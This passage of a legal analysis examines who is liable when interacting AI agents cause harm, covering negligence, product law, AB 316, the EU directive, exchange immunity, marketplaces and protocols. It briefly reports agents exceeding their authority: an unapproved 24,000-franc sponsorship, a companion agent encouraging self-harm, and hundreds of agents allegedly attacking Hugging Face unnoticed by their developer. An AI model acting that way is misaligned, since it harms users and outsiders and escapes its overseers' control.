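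If a system is too opaque for anyone to find the mistake, a court may infer carelessness from the harm itself. Gabison and Xian note that this would turn negligence into something close to strict liability, under which a defendant pays even if it was careful. But the inference is more convincing against one company that ran the whole system than against three that each controlled part of it.

A negligence claim fails if everyone took reasonable care. If the companies had agreed on the meaning of "minimum", fitted frost protection and tested the agents together, and a rare combination of settings had still frozen the pipes, the neighbour would have no claim in negligence. In the delivery marketplace, causation is also a problem, because removing any single firm's requests would not have prevented the overload.

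### Defective products and their components

US law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is an error in making a product that leaves it different from what its maker intended. The heating case is almost the opposite, because every agent worked as intended. A design defect is a feature that brings more risk than benefit. To prove one, the neighbour would usually have to describe a reasonable alternative design that was safer, affordable and practical. A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a danger the design could not remove.

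The boiler agent's lack of frost protection looks like a design defect, and a safer design is easy to describe. If the boiler company's instructions did not explain that "minimum" meant off, the neighbour could also claim failure to warn. So product liability can cover harm from agents that worked as specified, although proving a design defect is often close to proving negligence.

Deciding whose product was defective is harder. The boiler agent might be safe with energy agents that send a temperature, and the energy agent might be safe with boilers that have frost protection, so each company can blame the other's design.

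The neighbour also has to show that the agent is a product. Software has features of both a product and a service, and courts decide case by case. If an agent counts as a service, the neighbour usually has to prove negligence instead. Gabison and Xian think that agents become more like services as they become more autonomous, which would make product liability less useful for the most capable ones.

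Product liability also has rules for components, such as the brakes in a car. Anita Srinivasan, in a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that these rules assume fixed parts chosen in advance. An orchestrator chooses other companies' agents while it runs, so a court would first have to decide whether its developer had "assembled" a product out of parts it never selected. The answer is uncertain, but "we didn't choose the parts" is a weak excuse for a company that sells software to choose them. If a carmaker let a computer buy brakes each morning from the cheapest supplier, few people would accept that the carmaker had not chosen the brakes. The excuse is stronger for parts further along the chain. The boiler, for example, was already in the house, and the assistant company may never have heard of its maker.

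### Liability for those who act on one's behalf

Under vicarious liability, a taxi company pays when its driver injures a pedestrian while taking a customer somewhere, even if the company hired and trained the driver carefully. The neighbour would benefit if the assistant company were similarly liable for the agents its orchestrator used.

The law of agency does not fit software well. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) describe a legal agent as a person who agrees to act for someone else, under that party's control, and who faces consequences for going too far. If you authorise someone to spend $100 on a delivery and they spend $150, they may owe you the extra $50. Software cannot agree to anything or owe money, so Riedl and Desai treat agency law as a guide to good practice and warn against equating software with a human agent.

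The neighbour could instead argue that one company was acting for another. But someone who hires an independent contractor and lets the contractor decide how to do the work is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The assistant company gave the energy company a goal but did not specify a method, so it would probably avoid vicarious liability.

Vicarious liability holds one party responsible for a wrong that another committed, so it does not cover emergent harm if nobody acted wrongfully. If the energy company committed a wrong by designing its agent carelessly, the neighbour could collect from the assistant company by proving that it controlled how the energy company worked.

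### Liability of several wrongdoers together

Joint and several liability would let the neighbour collect the whole $40,000 from any one of the liable companies. Gabison and Xian report that courts use it when they cannot separate the causes of a loss. They expect it to appeal to judges who want to avoid competing expert testimony about a team of AI agents. Not all states apply it in the same way. Arizona and New Jersey, for example, had different rules in the Überlingen litigation.

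The rule makes compensation easier to collect, but it does not make anyone liable. In the heating case, the neighbour must still show that at least one company was careless or sold a defective product. In the delivery marketplace, the owners of the food would need a claim against a firm before they could ask it to pay the other firms' shares.

US law can also hold people liable for acting together. Yao explains that this covers someone who wrongs a victim as part of a common plan, or who knowingly gives substantial help to another person's breach of duty. Three companies that made their agents compatible planned to cooperate, but not to do anything wrongful, and the seven delivery firms did not cooperate at all.

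Strict liability for dangerous activities would avoid most of these difficulties, because the neighbour would not have to prove carelessness. Gabison and Xian suggest that courts might extend it to teams of agents if the teams harmed outsiders too often. Courts seem unlikely to do so soon, while there is so little evidence of emergent harm outside the laboratory.

### California's AB 316 and the single-agent argument

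Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was at fault, according to the text in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025).

The law firm Baker Botts thinks AB 316 only makes explicit what courts were likely to decide anyway. *AI and Liability* (Schneier 2026) reports that a German court took a similar approach in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves.

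In the heating case, AB 316 would stop the assistant company from arguing that its orchestrator chose the energy agent by itself, but the company could still blame the energy company's design. The law matters even less in the delivery marketplace. The firms there have no need to plead autonomy, because their defence is that the agents did exactly what people had told them to do.

Srinivasan argues that AB 316, like most current thinking on liability, assumes that a person authorised one particular AI system to act and that its developer can be identified. Both assumptions may fail in a chain of agents. No person chose the combination of agents, and the company that deployed the orchestrator may not know which other agents the orchestrator used. A victim therefore struggles to prove which agent caused the harm, and a court has no evidence for dividing the fault. Srinivasan wants the law to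 require a record at every handoff between agents and a verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer. Srinivasan's third proposal, for rules on dividing liability between developers, is part of the broader question of which liability rules to choose.

The argument about evidence is convincing, because without a record of the word "minimum", the neighbour might never learn why the boiler was off. Causes will become harder to trace as the number of agents grows. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes tasks spread over thousands of subagents, whose decisions no human can easily reconstruct afterwards (Farrar, 2026, in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

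Srinivasan's argument about doctrine is weaker. It objects that when three companies' systems interact, AB 316 does not specify which company is barred from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. But the law covers any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI alleged to have caused the harm, so all three could be barred. Courts can also hold a company responsible for its part in a combination of factors it did not choose. After the Überlingen collision, a Spanish court determined the share of the responsibility that fell on the makers of the collision-avoidance devices, even though they had not chosen the controller, the pilots or the airline manual.

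Seven complete logs would not be enough for the delivery marketplace either, because the owners of the food would still need a rule that made somebody pay.

### Yao's interaction-based framework

Yao is more optimistic about existing law and considers the problem "diagnostic rather than doctrinal". Courts already know how to deal with contractors, professional advisers and wayward employees, but Yao argues that they lack a way to decide which of these an AI agent most resembles in a given case. Yao's framework sorts each harmful step by how it relates to the user's plan.

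| Interaction | Example | Closest existing rule | Who is likely to be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | A person controls each step | Defects and warnings | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| Collaboration, agent chooses the means | A user asks for a booking | Independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user approved the means |
| Collaboration, person follows the agent's advice | A lawyer relies on AI research | Professional reliance | Depends on whether the system disclosed its uncertainty |
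| Autonomous drift | A companion agent starts to encourage self-harm | An employee who abandons the job | The developer, for a defective design |

To classify a step, a court would check the agent's logs to see whether a person set a goal, whether the agent's recorded actions connect that goal to the harmful step, and whether the step was within the agent's permissions. It would also check whether the agent took a high-risk step, such as one that cannot be undone or affects outsiders, without asking for confirmation.

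Yao gives the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao classifies this as collaboration, not drift, because the sponsorship was a means to the goal Heyneman had set. But Heyneman had not approved the sponsorship, so the developer, the tool provider or the deployer may be liable if the system had no spending cap and did not ask him to confirm.

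This result is sensible, but it does not follow from the old rules alone. When an employee abandons the job for private purposes, the employer stops being liable and the employee can be sued. An AI agent cannot be sued, so Yao makes the developer liable under product law instead. Similarly, a contractor is normally liable for its own methods, and Yao puts the developer in the contractor's place. Both changes are reasonable, and they suggest that existing law needs reform as well as a better diagnosis.

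The framework mainly concerns one person and one agent, and Yao mentions chains of agents only as a future difficulty. In the heating case, the homeowner set a goal, every step served it, and turning a boiler down looks too routine to need confirmation. The framework would assign responsibility to "the developer", but this case has three developers.

Yao also proposes a standard of care for developers. A reasonable agent would confirm high-risk actions, show how certain it is, check during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. If records were missing, a court could hold that against whoever controlled the logging. All seven delivery agents could confirm their actions, disclose their uncertainty and keep proper records, and still overload the marketplace. One of the suggested checks, a limit on how many calls an agent may make,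 would help. But a firm that cannot see its rivals' requests cannot know that the safe limit is 14 a second and not 22.

### Gabison and Xian's principal-agent analysis

Gabison and Xian start from the relationship between a principal, who delegates a task, and the agent that carries it out. The agent often knows more than the principal and may do things the principal cannot observe. A chain of agents makes this problem worse, because the principal may talk only to the orchestrator and never see what the agents below it do.

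They call the problems that arise when agents coordinate "emergent liability". They argue that if only the orchestrator's company had to pay, the makers of the other agents would have no reason to improve them. They prefer contracts that settle in advance who bears which loss, with joint and several liability when the causes cannot be separated. In the heating case, a contract between the companies would spare them a dispute, but the neighbour is not a party to it and would still have to establish a claim.

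In one of Gabison and Xian's examples, a customer hires a company to send a birthday cake from New York to Salt Lake City. The company's system hires one firm to fly the cake to Utah and another to deliver it by drone. The drone malfunctions and drops the cake on a passer-by, who sues the customer and all three companies. Gabison and Xian do not say who should win. Because the malfunction makes the drone firm the obvious defendant, the example does not cover the harder case in which every part works but someone is still harmed.

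Their analysis handles emergent harm better than Yao's, because joint and several liability does not require anyone to identify the decisive agent. It still requires a careless company, a defective product or an activity so risky that the law makes everyone engaged in it pay. They limit their discussion to systems of up to a few tens of agents and thought that systems of a hundred or more would not be practical any time soon, but hundreds of agents have since taken part in the Hugging Face attack.

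### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further towards covering emergent harm than AB 316 does. It entered into force in December 2024, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). It applies to products that reach the market after that date, while the old directive still covers earlier ones. A substantial software update can count as a new product, so many existing agents may soon come under the new rules.

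The adopted text from the Council of the EU defines software as a product, whereas US courts still decide case by case whether it is one. Under the EU text, liability does not depend on fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, even if it meets its maker's specification. A court must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products likely to be used with it. An energy-saving agent will obviously be used with boilers, so if the heating case happened in the EU, the neighbour could argue that the agent was defective because it relied on a word that boilers might interpret differently.

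The neighbour's case would also be easier to prove. Once the neighbour had presented a plausible claim, the court could order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, and it would presume a defect if they refused. If the case were still too complex to prove in the ordinary way, the neighbour would need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, was likely, and the court would then presume it. The companies could try to rebut that presumption.

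The directive also makes manufacturers liable for defective components, including other companies' software that connects to their product. The connection must be within the manufacturer's control, which it is if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. For instance, a television maker that advertises a video app is liable for defects in the app even if the customer downloads it later from another company. An assistant company that keeps a list of approved agents has clearly consented to their use. If its orchestrator can search the open internet for agents, a court would have to decide whether general permission to connect to strangers' agents counts as consent to each one. Not having chosen the agent would again be a poor excuse, but the directive's wording leaves room for the argument.

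If several companies are liable for the same damage, the neighbour can recover the full amount from one of them, and that company can then seek reimbursement from the others. A company cannot reduce what it owes the neighbour by showing that an outsider's act also contributed to the damage.

The directive still has important gaps for emergent harm:

- **Business losses.** It compensates only natural persons, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. If the spoiled food in the delivery marketplace was commercial stock, its owners would get nothing under the directive.
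- **Unforeseeable combinations.** A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Published experiments on how agents overload shared systems will make this harder to prove.
- **Non-commercial software.** It does not cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

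The owners of the food would have to rely on contracts or on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it. In an interview with Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new proposal.

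### The AI Act and Singapore's framework

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems in advance and does not itself decide who compensates a victim. It places duties on providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and on deployers, who use them professionally. Srinivasan points out that these roles become hard to apply when an agent calls another provider's tool while it runs. Responsibility then spreads across the deployer and the makers of the model, the system and the tool, and none of them can see the whole chain. The Act may still help victims indirectly through the Product Liability Directive. If a company breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, a court applying the directive must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

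In January 2026, Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Srinivasan describes as the first government framework specifically for such systems. It is guidance and does not give victims a new right to sue, but a court judging negligence might treat it as evidence of what a careful company would do.

### The US federal debate

The Trump administration wants to rely mainly on existing liability law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. This assumes that existing law makes them liable, but the main US hacking law, for example, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own.

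Stanciuc also reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, that existing rules might hold nobody liable if an agent does something that would be a crime for a person. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to make AI companies answerable. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) also finds gaps in liability, especially for the developers of the underlying models.

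Members of Congress have proposed ways to fill gaps in liability law. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Only Trahan's draft would remove the need to find a careless company, which is the main obstacle in a case of emergent harm. But it focuses on developers, whereas the delivery marketplace overloaded because of how seven users and an operator had set things up.

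### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. He argues that the company's practices are a public nuisance because they endanger the public, and he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

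The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in a coordinated attack lasting about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. These agents misbehaved, so a ruling would not directly settle who pays when every agent follows its specification. One company also built and ran all of them, so the court need not divide liability among several companies.

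The state's reasoning could still matter in such cases because it does not depend on showing which agent took the decisive step. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The neighbour with the flooded flat could make a similar argument against a company whose orchestrator combined agents that nobody had tested together. But the neighbour would also have to prove that this choice caused the $40,000 of damage, whereas California is asking mainly for penalties and changes in conduct.

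## Liability of exchanges, marketplaces and protocol developers

Victims may also want to sue whoever supplied the system the agents used to interact. Operators usually reply that they only provided the system and that other people decided how to use it. US courts have tested that defence for stock exchanges, online marketplaces and a trading protocol, and it has worked best for the protocol.

### Regulatory immunity

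A US stock exchange runs a market as a business and also regulates that market, disciplining its member brokers and halting trading when necessary. The SEC supervises both roles. Regulatory immunity protects the exchange from lawsuits for damages only when it acts as a regulator.

Courts justify immunity for exchanges by reasoning that Congress gave the exchanges work that a government agency would otherwise do, and that people could not have sued the agency for doing it. A practical reason for immunity is that an exchange might otherwise decide whether to stop trading based on who was likelier to sue, since either choice costs some people money.

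Where immunity applies, it ends a case before the investor can demand internal documents, and the judge does not ask whether the exchange acted reasonably or honestly. Immunity also covers decisions not to act. But the exchange must prove that it is entitled to immunity, and the SEC can still punish it.

The immunity doctrine developed when exchanges belonged to their members. Exchanges are now profit-making companies that compete for business, and courts have narrowed the immunity in response, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, said exchanges "cannot have it both ways" by keeping the profits for shareholders while avoiding responsibility for harm.

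### Nasdaq and the Facebook share sale

Facebook first sold shares to the public on 18 May 2012, offering 421 million at $38 each through the Nasdaq exchange. Nasdaq opened trading with an auction. Its software collected orders, then took a millisecond or two to calculate the price at which the most shares would change hands. It then checked whether anyone had cancelled an order during the calculation and, if so, recalculated the price.

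Each new calculation accounted for only one cancellation. So many investors were changing their orders that more cancellations kept arriving, and the software looped. The harm came from the number of cancellations arriving together. As in the delivery marketplace, the participants had done nothing wrong and the check was working as designed.

But Nasdaq had good reason to expect heavy traffic. It had simulated 40,000 orders before the opening, but the real auction received more than 496,000. Earlier tests had also revealed the weakness that caused the loop.

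According to the SEC (2013), Nasdaq's leaders decided on an emergency call to remove a few lines of code and go ahead, although they did not understand the root cause. The auction then ran 19 minutes behind the incoming orders and left out more than 38,000 of them. About 30,000 stayed stuck for more than two hours. Some investors who should have sold at the opening price of $42 sold later for less. Others had bought shares but received no confirmation, so they did not know what they owned while the price was falling.

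Investors sued Nasdaq, alleging losses of more than $500 million. Federal judge Robert Sweet divided their claims in *In re Facebook, Inc., IPO Securities & Derivative Litigation* (2013) according to which of Nasdaq's two roles each claim concerned.

| Claim | Could it proceed? | Nasdaq's role |
|---|---|---|
| It designed and tested the auction software carelessly | Yes | Business |
| It praised its technology and never corrected the claims | Yes | Business |
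| It failed to halt trading or cancel trades | No | Regulator |
| Its messages to traders during the failure were misleading | No | Regulator |

Sweet pointed out that the government had never delegated to Nasdaq any power to design or test exchange software. By contrast, he called the capacity to suspend trading "a quintessentially regulatory function". He also warned that if a decision about halting trading protected an exchange from liability for earlier software mistakes, the exchange could excuse any faulty software by showing that it had considered a halt after the software failed.

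The line is workable, but it can seem arbitrary to the person who lost money. An investor harmed by the loop could sue, while one harmed because trading continued after the loop could not, even if the decision to continue trading was the worse one.

Nasdaq also relied on a New York rule that people who suffer only a financial loss usually cannot sue for negligence unless they had a contract with the defendant. Sweet allowed the claim because Nasdaq had promoted the sale, accepted the orders and profited from them, and because the victims were an identifiable group who had traded on one day. The rule applies well beyond exchanges. It would probably not block a claim by the owners of spoiled food, since they lost property, but it might block one by a restaurant that lost only a day's sales because the vans never came.

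The ruling did not decide whether Nasdaq had been negligent, and no trial ever did. Nasdaq paid in three ways:

- **A penalty.** It paid the SEC $10 million, then the largest penalty ever against an exchange.
- **Compensation for members.** The SEC let it change its rules to pay its members up to $62 million.
- **A settlement with investors.** In 2015 it agreed to pay $26.5 million, of which the lawyers could request up to a third, as Frank Pustorino explains in *NASDAQ and the Facebook IPO Settlement* (2016).

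The compensation and the settlement came to at most $88.5 million, less than a fifth of the alleged loss. The penalty was smaller than one of Nasdaq's gains from the failure, a profit of about $10.8 million on Facebook shares. Nasdaq had ended up owing more than three million of the shares through an account that its rules did not allow, and it made the profit when it bought them back.

Nasdaq admitted no wrongdoing. Law360's *In re: Facebook, Inc., IPO Securities and Derivative Litigation* reports that a judge refused to vacate the immunity ruling after the settlement. Later investors can therefore still cite it.

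### Services sold to the fastest traders

The city of Providence, Rhode Island, and several pension funds sued a group of exchanges in 2014 over services for high-frequency traders. The exchanges sold detailed data feeds that usually arrived sooner than the public feed, and rented out space for traders' servers next to their own. They also offered special order types, some of which allegedly stayed hidden until a share reached a certain price and then jumped ahead of other investors' orders.

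The trial judge held that immunity covered the data feeds and the order types. The Second Circuit disagreed in *City of Providence, et al. v. BATS Global Markets, Inc., et al* (2017). It held that an exchange is "acting as a regulated entity" when it operates its own market rather than overseeing its members. None of the three services involved oversight, so immunity covered none of them. The SEC had approved services of these kinds, but its approval did not make selling them a form of regulation.

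This reasoning applies well to markets where AI agents trade. In the *Magentic Marketplace* experiments, agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so an operator could charge businesses a lot for a faster connection. Even if a future law gave operators regulatory duties, selling faster connections would be hard to describe as one of them.

The investors defeated the exchanges' claim of immunity, but in March 2022 the trial judge dismissed the case because the investors' expert reports were inadmissible, which left no evidence that the exchanges' conduct had harmed their own trades, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Case Over High-Frequency Trading Led by Providence, Boston Pension* (2022). The investors appealed the next month, as FX News Group's *Institutional investors challenge major stock exchanges’ win in HFT case* (2022) reported. Victims of a distorted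 agent marketplace could also struggle to prove their own losses. A restaurant might prove that the market favoured faster rivals but be unable to identify any customer it had lost.

### Caps on what exchanges owe their members

Exchanges also limit their liability by contract. Before Facebook's IPO, Nasdaq's Rule 4626 excluded liability for losses from using its market, except those caused by certain system failures. For these losses, Nasdaq could pay its members a combined total of up to $500,000 a month, or the amount its insurance paid if that was higher.

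The cap had an odd effect in the Facebook case. Ordinary investors could sue for negligence because they were not members of the exchange, but the trading firm First New York could not, because it was a member and the rule bound it.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) has a similar arrangement. Its Rule 17 excluded liability to members except as Rule 18 allowed, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Proposed Rule Changes*. Rule 18 lets members claim for losses from a system failure. But a division of the exchange decides whether such a failure occurred while an order was executing, according to a memo by the NYSE (2022). The exchange therefore helps to judge claims against itself.

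A faulty software update can cost a member of an exchange millions of dollars. On 3 June 2024, one such update made shares in companies such as Berkshire Hathaway appear to plunge, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Interactive Brokers Books $48 Million Loss on NYSE Glitch* (2024). Customers of Interactive Brokers rushed to buy, and some of their orders went through at much higher prices. The broker took over many of these trades to spare its customers. Interactive Brokers (2024) said the NYSE then rejected its claims in full, leaving it with a loss of about $48 million.

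Suppose the delivery marketplace had copied Nasdaq's old cap and had no insurance. The owners of the spoiled food would get at most $500,000 of their $700,000 loss, and less if anyone else had a claim that month. The cap would bind them only if they had agreed to the marketplace's terms, either because they were the delivery firms or because they had signed up separately. Owners who had not agreed could sue for the full amount.

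A cap on liability can be reasonable, because an operator that charges small fees may be unable to insure every transaction it handles. The SEC must approve an exchange's rules, and the public can comment on them first. Nobody has to approve the terms of an ordinary online marketplace, so the main check on an unfair cap there is that a court may refuse to enforce it.

### When a marketplace counts as the seller

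Online marketplaces have no regulatory immunity. The main question in lawsuits over defective goods has been whether the marketplace counts as a seller, because sellers may be liable for a defective product even if they were careful. State courts have disagreed, mostly in cases against Amazon.

In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a replacement laptop battery that exploded and burned its buyer. Another company had offered the battery on Amazon's website, but Amazon had stored it, taken the payment and shipped it in an Amazon box. The court reasoned that, whatever Amazon's role was called, it stood between the buyer and the seller at every important step and could press sellers to make their products safer. A year later, in *Loomis v. Amazon*, another California appeals court extended this approach to a hoverboard that the seller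 had shipped directly to the customer.

The Texas Supreme Court took a narrower view in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021). A toddler had swallowed a battery from a remote control that a third party had sold through Amazon's site. Amazon had stored and shipped this product too, but the court held that it was not a seller under Texas law because it had never owned the remote.

California's approach fits agent marketplaces better. An operator could use its own software to choose the supplier, negotiate the price, take the payment and arrange delivery without owning the goods. Under the Texas rule it would never be the seller, however much of the transaction it controlled. The buyer would have to pursue the supplier, which might be abroad or impossible to find. However, ownership is easy to check, while a test based on control leaves a small marketplace unsure how much help it can offer before it becomes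 liable.

Neither approach would help the owners of the spoiled food, because van bookings are services. The owners would need to show that the operator ran its marketplace carelessly.

### Section 230 and what agents write

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a false review, the victim can sue the user but generally not the website. The protection also covers most decisions about which posts to leave up or take down.

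The operator's protection therefore depends heavily on who created the information. In a second-hand market, a seller's agent might describe a broken tablet as nearly new. If the seller chose and instructed the agent, the description looks like ordinary user content, and the operator has a strong defence. If the operator supplied the agent, the buyer can argue that the operator helped create the description, and the law withholds protection from a service that is responsible for information even "in part".

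In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a flatmate-finding website required users to answer questions about their sex and sexual orientation, and used the answers to match them. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect the required questions or the matching based on them, but did protect the site for what users wrote in an open comments box. A court might therefore give less protection to an agent marketplace that makes agents fill in a misleading form than to one that passes on their messages unchanged.

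Section 230 may not apply when the complaint is about how a service works. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of teenagers killed in a high-speed car crash argued that Snapchat's speed filter had encouraged reckless driving. The appeals court let the case proceed because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product, not as a publisher.

Another federal appeals court ruled the other way in *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019). A man's former partner had used fake profiles on the dating app to send strangers to his home and workplace. The man argued that the app lacked basic safety features, but the court held that Section 230 barred his claim because the harm came from what the former partner had posted.

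The two rulings are consistent if the test is whether the harm depended on the content. The delivery marketplace would have become overloaded no matter what the booking requests contained, so the owners of the food have a good argument that Section 230 is irrelevant. The overstated description of the tablet is closer to *Herrick*, because the harm depended on the content. Double promises fall in between, because the seller's message misled the buyer, but the operator could have prevented the problem by reserving the item, without reading any messages.

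### Leaving agents unmoderated as a design choice

Operators may argue that they did not choose what the agents did to one another. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, offer a way to answer this. They want courts to examine how an AI system behaves as evidence about the people behind it, without treating the system as a legal person. They look at three features:

| What the court examines | What it stands in for |
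|---|---|
| The goals the system pursues | Intent |
| The consequences it predicts | Foresight |
| The safeguards built into it | The standard of care |

The court would then place these findings on a graph of who and what influenced the outcome, and use it to divide fault among developers, deployers and users. In Mukherjee and Chang's example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several others that copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, and each human can blame the agents' autonomy. Under the proposed method, the court would trace the copying back to human decisions, such as releasing, without adequate safeguards, an agent that could create others.

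Under this approach, allowing unmoderated interaction in a marketplace is a design choice. Somebody decided that agents could send any number of requests, or could contract with strangers without a check. The marketplace's operator can't use "We only let them interact" as an excuse, because letting them interact is the decision under examination.

This argument is convincing for limits on requests, which an operator can set without judging what anyone says. It is weaker for false statements, because Congress passed Section 230 partly so that services would not be liable for failing to police their users' words. It also does not show that every marketplace needs moderation, since a court would still have to weigh the burden of the safeguard against the harm it would have prevented.

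The approach is also hard to apply to emergent harm. The three features describe a system that pursues a goal, but seven competing booking agents have seven goals, none of which was to overload the marketplace. Only the third feature, the safeguards, is much help to a court in that case. It suggests that the operator is responsible, and perhaps also firms whose agents did not slow down when replies took longer.

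### Uniswap and the missing wrongdoers

Some trading systems have no operator in the usual sense. Uniswap, for example, is a set of programs that people use to exchange crypto tokens. The programs run on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. Uniswap Labs developed the programs, but anyone can offer a new token on Uniswap without the company's permission.

A group of investors lost money on scam tokens and could not identify the issuers, so they sued Uniswap Labs, its chief executive Hayden Adams and some of the company's investors. Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed the case in August 2023, observing that the plaintiffs had "an identifiable injury but no identifiable defendant" (Southern District of New York, 2023). She compared the claim to suing the developer of a self-driving car because somebody had used the car to rob a bank.

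An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the federal claims in February 2025. The court thought it "defies logic" to hold the programs' developers liable for a stranger's misuse of them, CryptoSlate reported. But it sent the state-law claims back to Failla, and the plaintiffs rewrote them. She rejected the new versions too on 2 March 2026, and the plaintiffs may not file them again.

Her reasons, which Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses ‘Scam Token’ State Law Claims Against Creators* sets out, correspond to four tests:

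- **Knowledge.** General warnings about scams did not show that the defendants knew about these particular tokens.
- **Assistance.** "Merely creating an environment where fraud could exist" was not substantial help, especially since the frauds were only part of the activity on Uniswap.
- **Benefit.** The plaintiffs alleged that the system could collect fees for the defendants, but not that it had done so in the relevant period.
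- **Causation.** The plaintiffs had connected their losses to what the issuers did, not to anything the defendants did.

Croke Fairchild's *Platform ≠ Participant* (2026) compares this with *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which the US Supreme Court held in 2023 that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely because the group behind it used their services. The law firm also stresses that Uniswap was a neutral marketplace that never held its users' assets.

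Developers of agent protocols will find the ruling useful, but it is a weak precedent for emergent harm because the main claims accused the defendants of helping someone else commit a wrong. Failla could answer that the issuers were the real wrongdoers, even if nobody could find them. When seven agents overload a system by following their instructions, there is no fraud to assist and no unidentified wrongdoer to blame instead of the developer. A victim would have to argue that the developer's own design was careless, which is closer to the claim that got past immunity in the Nasdaq case.

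A protocol may also have more people in charge than its publicity suggests. *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023) concerned a crypto lending protocol from which thieves had stolen about $55 million. Its token holders could vote on how it was run. A federal court in California allowed a negligence claim to go forward on the theory that these holders were partners in a business and so could be personally liable for its debts. People who share control of a protocol so that it has no single owner could therefore have more liability than ordinary shareholders.

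### Bodies that write standards

Other protocols are only documents, published by a company or standards group that doesn't run any system itself. In cases about physical injuries, US courts have disagreed about whether similar bodies owe a duty to the public.

In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a negligence verdict against an association that set standards for blood banks. A patient had contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984, after the association declined to recommend a test that might have screened out the donor. Blood banks relied heavily on the association's standards, and it had sought that influence. The jury assigned the association 30% of the fault.

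A Washington appeals court reached a similar result in *Meneely v. S.R. Smith* (2000). A trade association had published a standard for matching diving boards with swimming pools. It learned that some divers could still hit the bottom but did not change the standard, and a teenager was later paralysed. Because the association had taken on the task of making pools safer, it had to do so with reasonable care.

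By contrast, a federal court in Louisiana held in *Commerce and Industry Insurance v. Grinnell* (1999) that the National Fire Protection Association owed no duty of care in a case about a warehouse fire. The association published fire safety standards, but it did not inspect buildings or certify products, and it could not force anyone to follow the standards.

The cases differ mainly in how much weight they give to formal control. An association that can't enforce its standard can still have great influence if everyone follows that standard, so the Louisiana court's reasoning seems too narrow for a dominant protocol. But liability could discourage volunteers from writing safety standards, and many useful protocols depend on unpaid work. A sensible dividing line is whether the group knew of the danger. A group that has learned of a specific danger and keeps recommending the same design is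 much easier to blame than one that failed to predict how strangers would use it.

In the Barcelona case about the Überlingen collision, the court did not hold the makers of the collision-avoidance devices liable for a design that a regulator had prescribed. If a private standards group had written the design, the families could have cited *Snyder* in a suit against the group.

### How the tests apply to four coordination layers

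Courts repeatedly consider control, profit, knowledge and the ability to prevent the harm, although they do not use one test for all these defendants. The table shows how these four factors apply to a typical example of each system. An orchestration library is ready-made code that other companies install to build their own orchestrators.

| | Exchange | Agent marketplace | Orchestration library | Open protocol |
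|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | Matches orders and can stop trading | Matches agents and sets limits, but users instruct the agents | Ends once another firm installs the code, unless the developer also hosts it | None over individual users |
| **Profit** | Fees for trades, data and faster access | Usually a fee or commission | Often none from the code itself | Often none directly |
| **Knowledge** | Sees orders as they arrive | Sees the total load | May know of a defect, but not of each use | May know of a weakness in the design |
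| **Ability to prevent** | High | High | Can change the default settings in a new version | Can revise the rules, but cannot make anyone adopt them |
| **Main defence** | Regulatory immunity and capped liability | Section 230 and its terms of use | The installing firm chose the settings | No duty to strangers |
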